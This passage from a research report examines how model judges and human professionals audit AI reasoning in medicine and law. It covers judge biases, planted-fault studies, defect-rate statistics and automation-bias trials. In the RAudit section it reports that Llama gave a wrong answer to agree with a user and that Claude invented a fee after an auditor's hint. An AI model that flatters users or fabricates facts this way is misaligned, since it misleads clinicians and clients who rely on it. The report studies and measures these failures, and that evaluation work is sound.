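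### How a judge can go wrong

A model judge may reward good writing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which model judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the style. In another study it cites, model judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, which human raters didn't do. A clinical trace that notes a missing blood test could therefore score lower than one that doesn't mention it.

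Knowing the final answer can also mislead a judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias, in which the judge ignores errors in the steps and considers only whether the result is correct. The flawed stroke-risk trace reached the correct total, so a judge that knows the total may not check the steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls flawed reasoning with a correct answer the most critical case. It also points out that judging a reasoning chain usually takes more ability than judging an answer, because the judge has to verify each step.

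Other people's opinions can have the same effect. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge inspected a database itself and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly, but still failed the run because it had read a false note from an earlier "expert" screening reporting a problem. An auditor who wants an independent second opinion from a judge shouldn't include the first opinion in its input.

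Using a judge from the same model family as the system under audit adds another risk. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a GPT-based judge may give high marks to clinical text containing errors that GPT models generally miss.

### What the judge gets to see

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much a judge's performance depends on the evidence it receives. AI agents looked up test results and placed orders in a simulated patient record. Ghafouri took 193 runs that had passed two automatic checkers and made 416 copies, each with one planted fault, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

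The table shows how often the judges flagged correct runs, and how much more often they flagged a faulty copy than its original.

| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged | Extra flags when the fault left the answer unchanged | Extra flags when the fault changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 point | 0 points |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 39% | 46 points | 16 points |
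| The same, plus the record's responses | 7% | 81 points | 68 points |
| The same, plus the agent's written reasoning | 6% | 81 points | 59 points |

A judge that sees only the answer can't detect a missing laboratory check, because the answer looks the same whether or not the agent did the check. Showing judges the record's responses made the biggest difference to false alarms. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a clinical value, perhaps because a confident account made the wrong value more believable. An auditor should give the judge the action log, and could ask for a verdict before showing it the reasoning.

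Medical training did not guarantee a better judge. MedGemma did worse than a general model of the same size and was the only one of the six to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full record caught 97 percent of the faults. That figure may overstate their performance, because the checker's rules cover several of the faults that Ghafouri planted.

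### Planted errors and deleted steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well model judges assess written reasoning. They started with 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which human labellers had approved every step. They then had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

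In the first test, the judge received the earlier steps and the rewritten one, and had to classify whether the rewritten step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to give the number of the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tests on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
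|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: faulty step flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: correct step flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: faulty solution flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: correct solution flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Whole solution: faulty step located exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek caught more faulty steps than any other judge in the first test, partly because it flagged so many steps overall. In the second test, even the best judge flagged 40 percent of the correct solutions. If one trace in ten were defective and a judge performed as o4-mini did in the second test, it would flag about 46 percent of all traces, and about four in five of the flagged traces would be sound.

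Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the three judges could raise detection of faulty steps above 98 percent, since the judges tend to miss different ones. But if a flag from one judge were enough to reject a step, the combination would also reject at least 29.6 percent of correct steps, because DeepSeek alone rejects that many.

In the third test, the judges rated the completeness of solutions from 0 to 4 after between 10 and 70 percent of the middle steps had been deleted. With 70 percent of those steps missing, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, compared with a reference score of about 2.2. The ratings were also a poor guide to which solutions were more complete (the highest correlation with the reference was 0.33).

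The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the deleted steps and was also one of the judges, so the size of the overrating is uncertain. Ghafouri cites similar evidence from medicine, a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but were near chance at detecting omissions. An auditor should check completeness against a list of required steps instead of asking a judge whether a trace seems complete.

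Mittal and Arike tested judges of what this report calls validity and completeness, though they call both properties faithfulness. The three judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But judges may do worse on legal and clinical reasoning, which is mostly prose, because o4-mini caught faulty steps more often when the steps contained many mathematical symbols.

### Hiding the correct answer from the judge

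*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proposes a "blind" auditor, a judge that is given a model's reasoning and conclusion but not the correct answer, so it can't rely on that answer. This also suits real use, where nobody knows the correct answer yet.

The auditor scores the trace from 0 to 1 on each of four questions:

- Does the conclusion follow from the steps?
- Does evidence support each claim?
- Did the model consider alternatives?
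- Is the evidence strong enough for a claim about cause and effect?

If the combined score is below a target (0.8 in the experiments), the auditor sends a critique and the model tries again. The scoring extends CRIT, the method behind the TRACE record format.

Chang and Geng first tried this on 500 school mathematics problems per model, adding a confident but wrong hint to each. The hints lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, and firmly worded critiques recovered 2.6 to 6.4 points. In one case, Llama 3.3 calculated 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 to agree with the user. The auditor pointed out the contradiction without supplying an answer, and the model corrected itself.

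The results were worse on 1,000 questions about cause and effect, which contained traps such as a hidden third factor that explains a correlation. The auditor detected 77 to 91 percent of the errors, but about half of the detected errors remained after the model revised its answer. The critiques also led models to abandon 21 to 32 percent of their correct answers. The net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 9.7. A hospital could use such critiques to select traces for a clinician to read, but these results don't support letting a model revise its advice automatically.

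The choice of judge also changed the results. When Chang and Geng replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5.2 as the judge, the measured rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned correct answers rose from 17.1 to 33.3 percent.

Hiding the right answer from an auditor doesn't remove every cue. In another example, Claude had correctly calculated that some fees were $9,500 over budget. The auditor didn't know the right answer, but it had seen the hint. Its politely worded audit mentioned the user's wrong figure, $11,403, and suggested that a setup fee might be missing. Claude then invented the fee.

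A blind auditor also can't correct a trace that is internally consistent but wrong. Chang and Geng found 51 causal questions on which no critique helped any model, because the reasoning was well organized and supported the wrong conclusion. They didn't test legal or clinical cases, where many errors are like this. The flawed stroke-risk trace is consistent, since one point for hypertension and one for age do add up to 2. To find the mistakes, a judge needs the patient's chart and the scoring table, even if the auditor withholds the correct total. For a legal trace, it needs the text of the cited decisions.

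### Correcting the defect rate

Once experts have labelled some traces, an auditor can calculate two figures for the judge. Sensitivity is the share of defective traces that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes. The flagged rate mixes real defects with false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

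true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose the anticoagulation assistant gave the correct recommendation in 500 cases and the judge flagged 60 of the traces (12 percent) as defective. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95, the estimated share of defective traces is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3 percent, which is about 47 traces. The judge flagged about 37 of these and missed 9 or 10, and its other 23 flags were false alarms.

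The result depends heavily on specificity, because most of the traces are sound. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the same 60 flags would imply a true rate of only 2.9 percent.

### How wide the interval should be

An auditor estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled traces, so the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. In the formula below, f is the flagged rate among n traces, r is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. Experts have labelled m₁ traces as defective and m₀ as sound.

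variance of r = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The 95 percent interval is roughly r plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The table applies this formula to the example.

| Expert labels | 95% interval for the 9.3% estimate |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, so the judge's error rates are certain | 5.5–13.1% |
| 100 sound and 100 defective traces | 2.8–15.8% |
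| 157 sound and 43 defective traces | 3.5–15.1% |
| No judge: experts review 200 random traces | 5.3–13.4% |

The third row follows a rule from Lee, Zeng and colleagues for dividing a fixed number of labels between sound and defective traces. Their small-sample adjustment to the formula would change the second row to about 1.5 to 15.4 percent.

The last row shows that if experts can label only 200 traces, reviewing a random sample themselves gives a narrower interval than using those labels to correct the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues similarly found that, on a benchmark of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they examined gave a better estimate than using the same labels directly. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the answers are bad, but a usable clinical product should have far fewer defects than that.

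Finding enough defective traces is also hard. At a defect rate of 9.3 percent, experts would have to read more than 1,000 random traces to find 100 defective ones. Evaluators can plant defects instead, as Ghafouri did, but planted defects may be easier or harder for a judge to detect than natural ones.

A model judge is still useful for deciding what experts should read. In the example, the 60 flagged traces contain about 37 of the 47 defects, so a clinician who read only those traces would find most of the defects in an eighth of the time.

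### Why the labelled cases must match

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled traces as on the audited ones. The labelled set can contain a higher share of defects, but its traces have to be of the same kind as the audited ones.

The measured benefit of a safety prompt can depend on which model judges the answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested whether a prompt that makes models list missing evidence reduces overconfident medical answers. Based on the main judge's ratings, the overconfident share fell from 49.3 to 24.7 percent, a drop of 24.6 points. Based on ratings of the same answers by a second judge, from another developer, the drop was only 13.1 points.

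Three physicians who didn't know the judges' verdicts also reviewed samples of the answers. Measured against their reviews, the main judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55. Correcting for these figures gives a rate of 7.8 percent under the ordinary prompt but an impossible −37 percent under the new one. A judge with a specificity of 0.55 would flag at least 45 percent of answers even if all were safe, but this one flagged only 24.7 percent under the new prompt, so its specificity must have been much higher for those answers. Afrasyab sensibly recommends using such verdicts to show the direction of a change, not to estimate absolute rates.

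The same problem arises when a hospital compares two products. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts made it look 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of labelled answers made Gemma look 33 points worse, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was close to zero because the judge was little better than chance at assessing Gemma's answers. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error.

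Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts from the experts' own count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = experts' defect rate in a sample + λ × (flagged rate in the audit − flagged rate in the sample)

The weight λ is smaller when the judge is worse, so a poor judge does little harm, but the hospital needs expert labels for each product. Suppose experts find defects in 8 percent of a further 100 random traces, and the judge flags 10 percent of those traces and 12 percent of the 500. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 10), or 9 percent. Even this method overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, putting it at 13 to 15 points.

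### When experts find no defects

If experts check 300 independent traces and find no defects, the true defect rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of finding no defects in 300 traces is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The upper limit on the defect rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of traces checked, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 traces with no defects.

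At a hospital that uses the assistant 10,000 times a year, a 1 percent defect rate means 100 defective traces. The rule also assumes that the experts catch every defect, but they miss some. If they catch 80 percent, the limit rises to about 1.25 percent. Ten traces from each of 30 patients aren't 300 independent cases, because the system may repeat the same mistake every time it reads a given patient's chart.

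An auditor can't substitute a model judge's verdicts for the experts' here. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should wrongly flag about 15 of 300 sound traces. If it flags none, its behavior has probably changed since the experts tested it.

### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough detail to tell what the defect rate measures and whether it would apply elsewhere. The example entries below are invented.

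| Item | Example entry for the anticoagulation assistant |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 500 traces with correct recommendations, drawn at random from all clinics, one per patient |
| Definition of a defect | A wrong or missing step in the stroke-risk score |
| System | Model name and settings, prompt version, and date of each request |
| Judge | Model and version, its instructions, and what it saw (chart, log and scoring table, but not the correct total) |
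| Judge's error rates | Sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, from 100 defective and 100 sound traces from this product |
| Result | 12% flagged, 9.3% after correction, 95% interval 2.8–15.8% |
| Expert agreement | Two cardiologists labelled every trace separately, with their agreement on each criterion, and a third settled disputes |
| Severity | Number of confirmed defects at each level of possible harm |

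The report should give separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations. Suppose 90 percent of the assistant's recommendations are correct, and the traces are defective for 9.3 percent of the correct recommendations and all of the incorrect ones. The combined defect rate is 18.4 percent. If a new version gets 95 percent right, the combined rate falls to 13.8 percent, even though the reasoning behind correct recommendations is no better. The auditor should also measure the judge's error rates separately for the two groups, because a judge that is influenced by the final recommendation will probably miss more defects when it is correct.

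A judge's sensitivity and specificity mean little if experts can't agree on what counts as a defect. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians on each criterion, and cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. A single overall figure, such as LEGIT's total score, can hide poor agreement on individual criteria.

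Human panels can disagree too. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of model judges agreed with the original expert panels better than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. If a report also gives how well the experts agreed with each other, readers can see whether low agreement with the judge reflects a poor judge or an unclear criterion.

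The definition of a defect should specify whether it covers validity, completeness or both. Faithfulness needs a separate entry that gives the results of counterfactual tests and the number of times the auditor ran each case.

Defects should be counted by severity, because a defect rate of 9.3 percent could consist mostly of missing guideline dates or mostly of invented risk factors. Ghafouri used four levels, from a lapse with no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death, and assigned them by fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed. A hospital should have clinicians set the levels before they see the results. It should also report how many of the most serious defects the judge missed. Ghafouri's study had only 12 faults at the most severe level, too few to show that a judge reliably catches them.

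## Whether reading the reasoning helps professionals catch errors

Rules that rely on professional review are based on the assumption that a competent reader who sees the reasons for a bad recommendation will notice that it is bad. FDA's "independent review" test depends on this assumption, and a lawyer's personal duty to verify depends on a similar one about sources. Experiments with clinicians only partly support the first assumption. Seeing the reasons has sometimes made doctors more accurate, but there is little evidence that it helps them reject wrong advice. Studies of legal work have measured errors as well as speed, but the main ones don't isolate the effect of showing the reasoning.

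### Wrong advice before chatbots

Jabbour and colleagues published an early test in JAMA in 2023. According to *AI Consilium*, it was a randomized study with written patient cases, in which clinicians saw recommendations from a systematically biased AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. The recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Such explanations typically highlight the parts of an image that contributed to the AI's answer, so one might expect a clinician to notice when the highlighted area is unrelated to the disease.

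Wrong advice can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating. The first 10 suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it, and a real product's errors might be easier or harder to notice.

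### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

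Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

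The score covers all six cases, so if the errors hurt performance only on the three altered ones, the loss there was about 28 points. Some of that loss may have come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. The trial also didn't vary whether physicians saw reasons, so it shows that trained physicians follow wrong advice, but not whether an explanation would have helped them catch the errors.

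### Showing the reasoning or only the answer

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, while the other three saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, in different formats.

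| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnoses that were correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
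| One diagnosis with a chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw a chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize and override the model's errors.

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often with and without the chain of thought, so the last column of the table doesn't support that conclusion. The comparison also used only four wrong diagnoses in one group and five in the other, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

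Much of the advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step, which could have raised the accuracy of the radiologists who read its output by up to 5 percentage points. When the researchers compared only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats, accuracy was 94.0 percent with the chain of thought and 89.6 percent with the short output, and the chain of thought had no significant effect. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most. In a regression that adjusted for whether the AI was right, the chain of thought was still associated with higher accuracy. The reasoning may therefore have helped somewhat, probably by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses.

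Bad reasoning doesn't seem to have made the radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis either. Those who read a chain of thought followed correct diagnoses 90.8 percent of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0 percent when it was wrong. Some of them may have noticed the faulty steps and agreed with the diagnosis for their own reasons. Still, an auditor shouldn't take a physician's acceptance of a recommendation as evidence that the reasoning behind it was right.

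Radiologists given the list of five diagnoses followed wrong first choices far more often. This result is awkward for FDA, which accepts a list of options but treats a single answer as a directive. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. The wrong diagnoses weren't the same in each group, which may explain part of the difference.

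### When explanations helped least

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of AI advice on 153 primary care physicians. Each physician saw photographs of 12 skin conditions, along with an image-recognition model's predictions, two or three of which were wrong. One group saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. GPT-4V wrote its explanation after the image-recognition model had made the prediction, so the text could not be a record of how that model had decided.

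Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that all four kinds of advice improved accuracy. The bare prediction helped physicians most, and the written explanations helped them least.

The researchers also found that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes. However, without AI the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. A better test would use conditions that physicians usually diagnose correctly, as the mammogram study did.

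Experiments with other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 percent with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7 percent, although 20 of them did worse with them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding a heat map brought it to 88.5 percent, which was not a significant improvement.

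### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Links to sources should be more useful than a model's account of its own reasoning, because the reader can open the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

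Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table shows what happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician judged at least one citation supportive | Physician judged no citation supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

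When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up their own correct answers about two times out of three if a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but almost never if none did.

Relying on the citations generally made sense, because CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation, compared with 65.8 percent of the others. It is risky in the minority of cases where a passage seems to support a wrong answer, such as when the passage is accurate but applies to a different kind of patient.

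These figures don't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to read a passage as supporting it. All the physicians saw citations, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse with the answer alone.

### Law students reviewing debt cases

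The most detailed legal study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), examines the judgments courts enter when a defendant doesn't respond. The researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases. There is usually no opposing lawyer to catch an error, and court staff spend about four minutes checking each case. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it.

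One AI assistant checks whether each legal requirement is met, such as whether the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment. A language model picks out relevant quotations and tables from the case file. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model uses the rest to write a recommendation and a short explanation, with links to the highlighted passages. The software check prevents invented quotations, but the model can still overlook or misread a passage.

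The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and 26 percent faster. They noticed 17 of 18 cases in which the plaintiff had asked for too much money, compared with 11 for the unaided students.

For other defects, the assistant made little difference. Each group caught three of the six cases in which the plaintiff hadn't proved that it owned the debt. For missing or unproven addresses, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 cases and those without it caught 13. Students who saw the AI's recommendations corrected most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

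The assisted students received a recommendation, an explanation and quotations together, so the study can't show which of them helped or whether the explanation made the assistant's errors easier to catch. To find out, researchers would need one group that sees only the recommendation, one that sees the recommendation and the quotations, and one that sees all three.

Worledge and colleagues summarize two earlier experiments. Choi and colleagues gave 59 law students drafting assignments and found that GPT-4 made them much faster, with little or no change in quality. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints and compared AI summaries with AI highlighting of the original text. Highlighting reduced the time by 30 percent without a measured drop in quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The Nielsen experiment is the closest of the three to a test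 of linked sources, though it didn't test a model's reasoning either. Its results favour directing lawyers to the text over summarizing it for them.

### Why show reasons that may be unfaithful

Despite these results, showing a system's reasons can still help, because a reader can spot a false premise whether or not the answer depended on it. Suppose the anticoagulation assistant reports only that the 58-year-old man scores 2 and should take the drug. His physician would have to calculate the score herself to find the error. If she also sees that the assistant gave him a point for his age, she may remember that those points start at 65.

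She can also notice a missing test if the trace includes a conclusion that depends on it. In CliniCARE-Bench, the outputs of several systems included the claim that an infection had been ruled out, though nobody had tested the patient's abdominal fluid. A physician who knew there had been no test would have rejected the claim immediately. She is less likely to notice a fact that is absent from the trace, such as the man's diabetes.

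The objection is that fluent reasons can make a reader more confident than the evidence justifies. The clearest support comes from people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when they saw only the prediction, and by 21.1 points when they also saw a written explanation. In one case, the model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma. The explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a real warning sign for melanoma but is also common in moles of that kind.

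For professionals, the evidence is weaker. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists who saw five options with short justifications followed wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw little or no explanation, but radiologists who saw a chain of thought did not. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language worsens automation bias. The risk is probably greatest when professionals work outside their own field, because they know less of what they need to judge the explanation.

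The form of the explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations of how a model reached its answer increased over-reliance, while explanations that helped people verify the answer could reduce it. To help the physician verify its answer, the anticoagulation assistant would list each condition in the scoring table with the points given and a link to the chart entry. She would then see diabetes listed with no points. A paragraph explaining why the drug is appropriate could easily omit diabetes without her noticing.

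### Deciding before seeing the advice

A professional who forms her own view first has something to compare the AI's advice with. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, argues that an early explanation draws attention to one possibility before the reader has thought of others. It recommends that people reach their own judgment and think of at least one alternative before they see the AI's advice.

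Xu, Hu and colleagues tested the effect of order and found that both physicians and members of the public did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they saw its advice first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia DBMI, reports that written explanations shown first made physicians especially deferential.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect people from following its mistakes. All the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their own answers before they saw CORA's, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested several ways of delaying advice on whether two photographs showed the same person, and none significantly improved overall performance. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those who asked for it were more likely to follow it, whether it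 was right or wrong.

Doctors may also stick too firmly to their first answer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose own diagnosis was wrong adopted the AI's correct one only 10 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct diagnosis 86 percent of the time.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested AI as both a first and a second opinion with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. This suggests that clinicians can give their own opinion first without losing the benefit of the advice. Logging that opinion and the final answer would also show auditors when the advice changed a clinician's mind.

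### Stated uncertainty and second reviewers

A system can also show the reader how likely it is to be wrong. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* compared an AI that showed its uncertainty with one that didn't, in a mock task of checking whether prescriptions were filled correctly. Pharmacists sometimes relied too much on the AI that didn't show its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription, even when the AI advised accepting it. In a pharmacy, that would cause some unnecessary checks and delays, which may be acceptable in exchange for fewer dangerous mistakes.

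*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial, similar in design to the Pakistani trial, that combined stated uncertainty with a second opinion from other models. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light whose colour depended on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families.

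Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but the interval is wide and the trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings. Also, the researchers planted the errors, and other models may find planted errors easier to catch than ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which they might make too.

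An automatic second reviewer would be harder to use for legal work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for planted errors in the citations of legal briefs. The system that found the most errors caught 83 percent of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. Systems reliably found invented cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or, as in Leiske, real cases that the brief had misrepresented. A lawyer who used such a system would still have to read the cited decisions.

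These trials used machines as second reviewers, so they don't show how well a human second reviewer would do. That reviewer should probably form a view before seeing the AI's explanation or the first reviewer's decision, because either could influence them.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further and argues that the person and the AI should judge each case separately and their answers should then be combined. The AI's reasons couldn't mislead the professional because she would never see them, but she also couldn't use them to spot a false premise. Combining the answers with a formula that can override the physician would also conflict with rules that leave the decision to her. A hospital could avoid this conflict by using the separate answers only to find disagreements, which the physician would then resolve by consulting the chart and the guideline.
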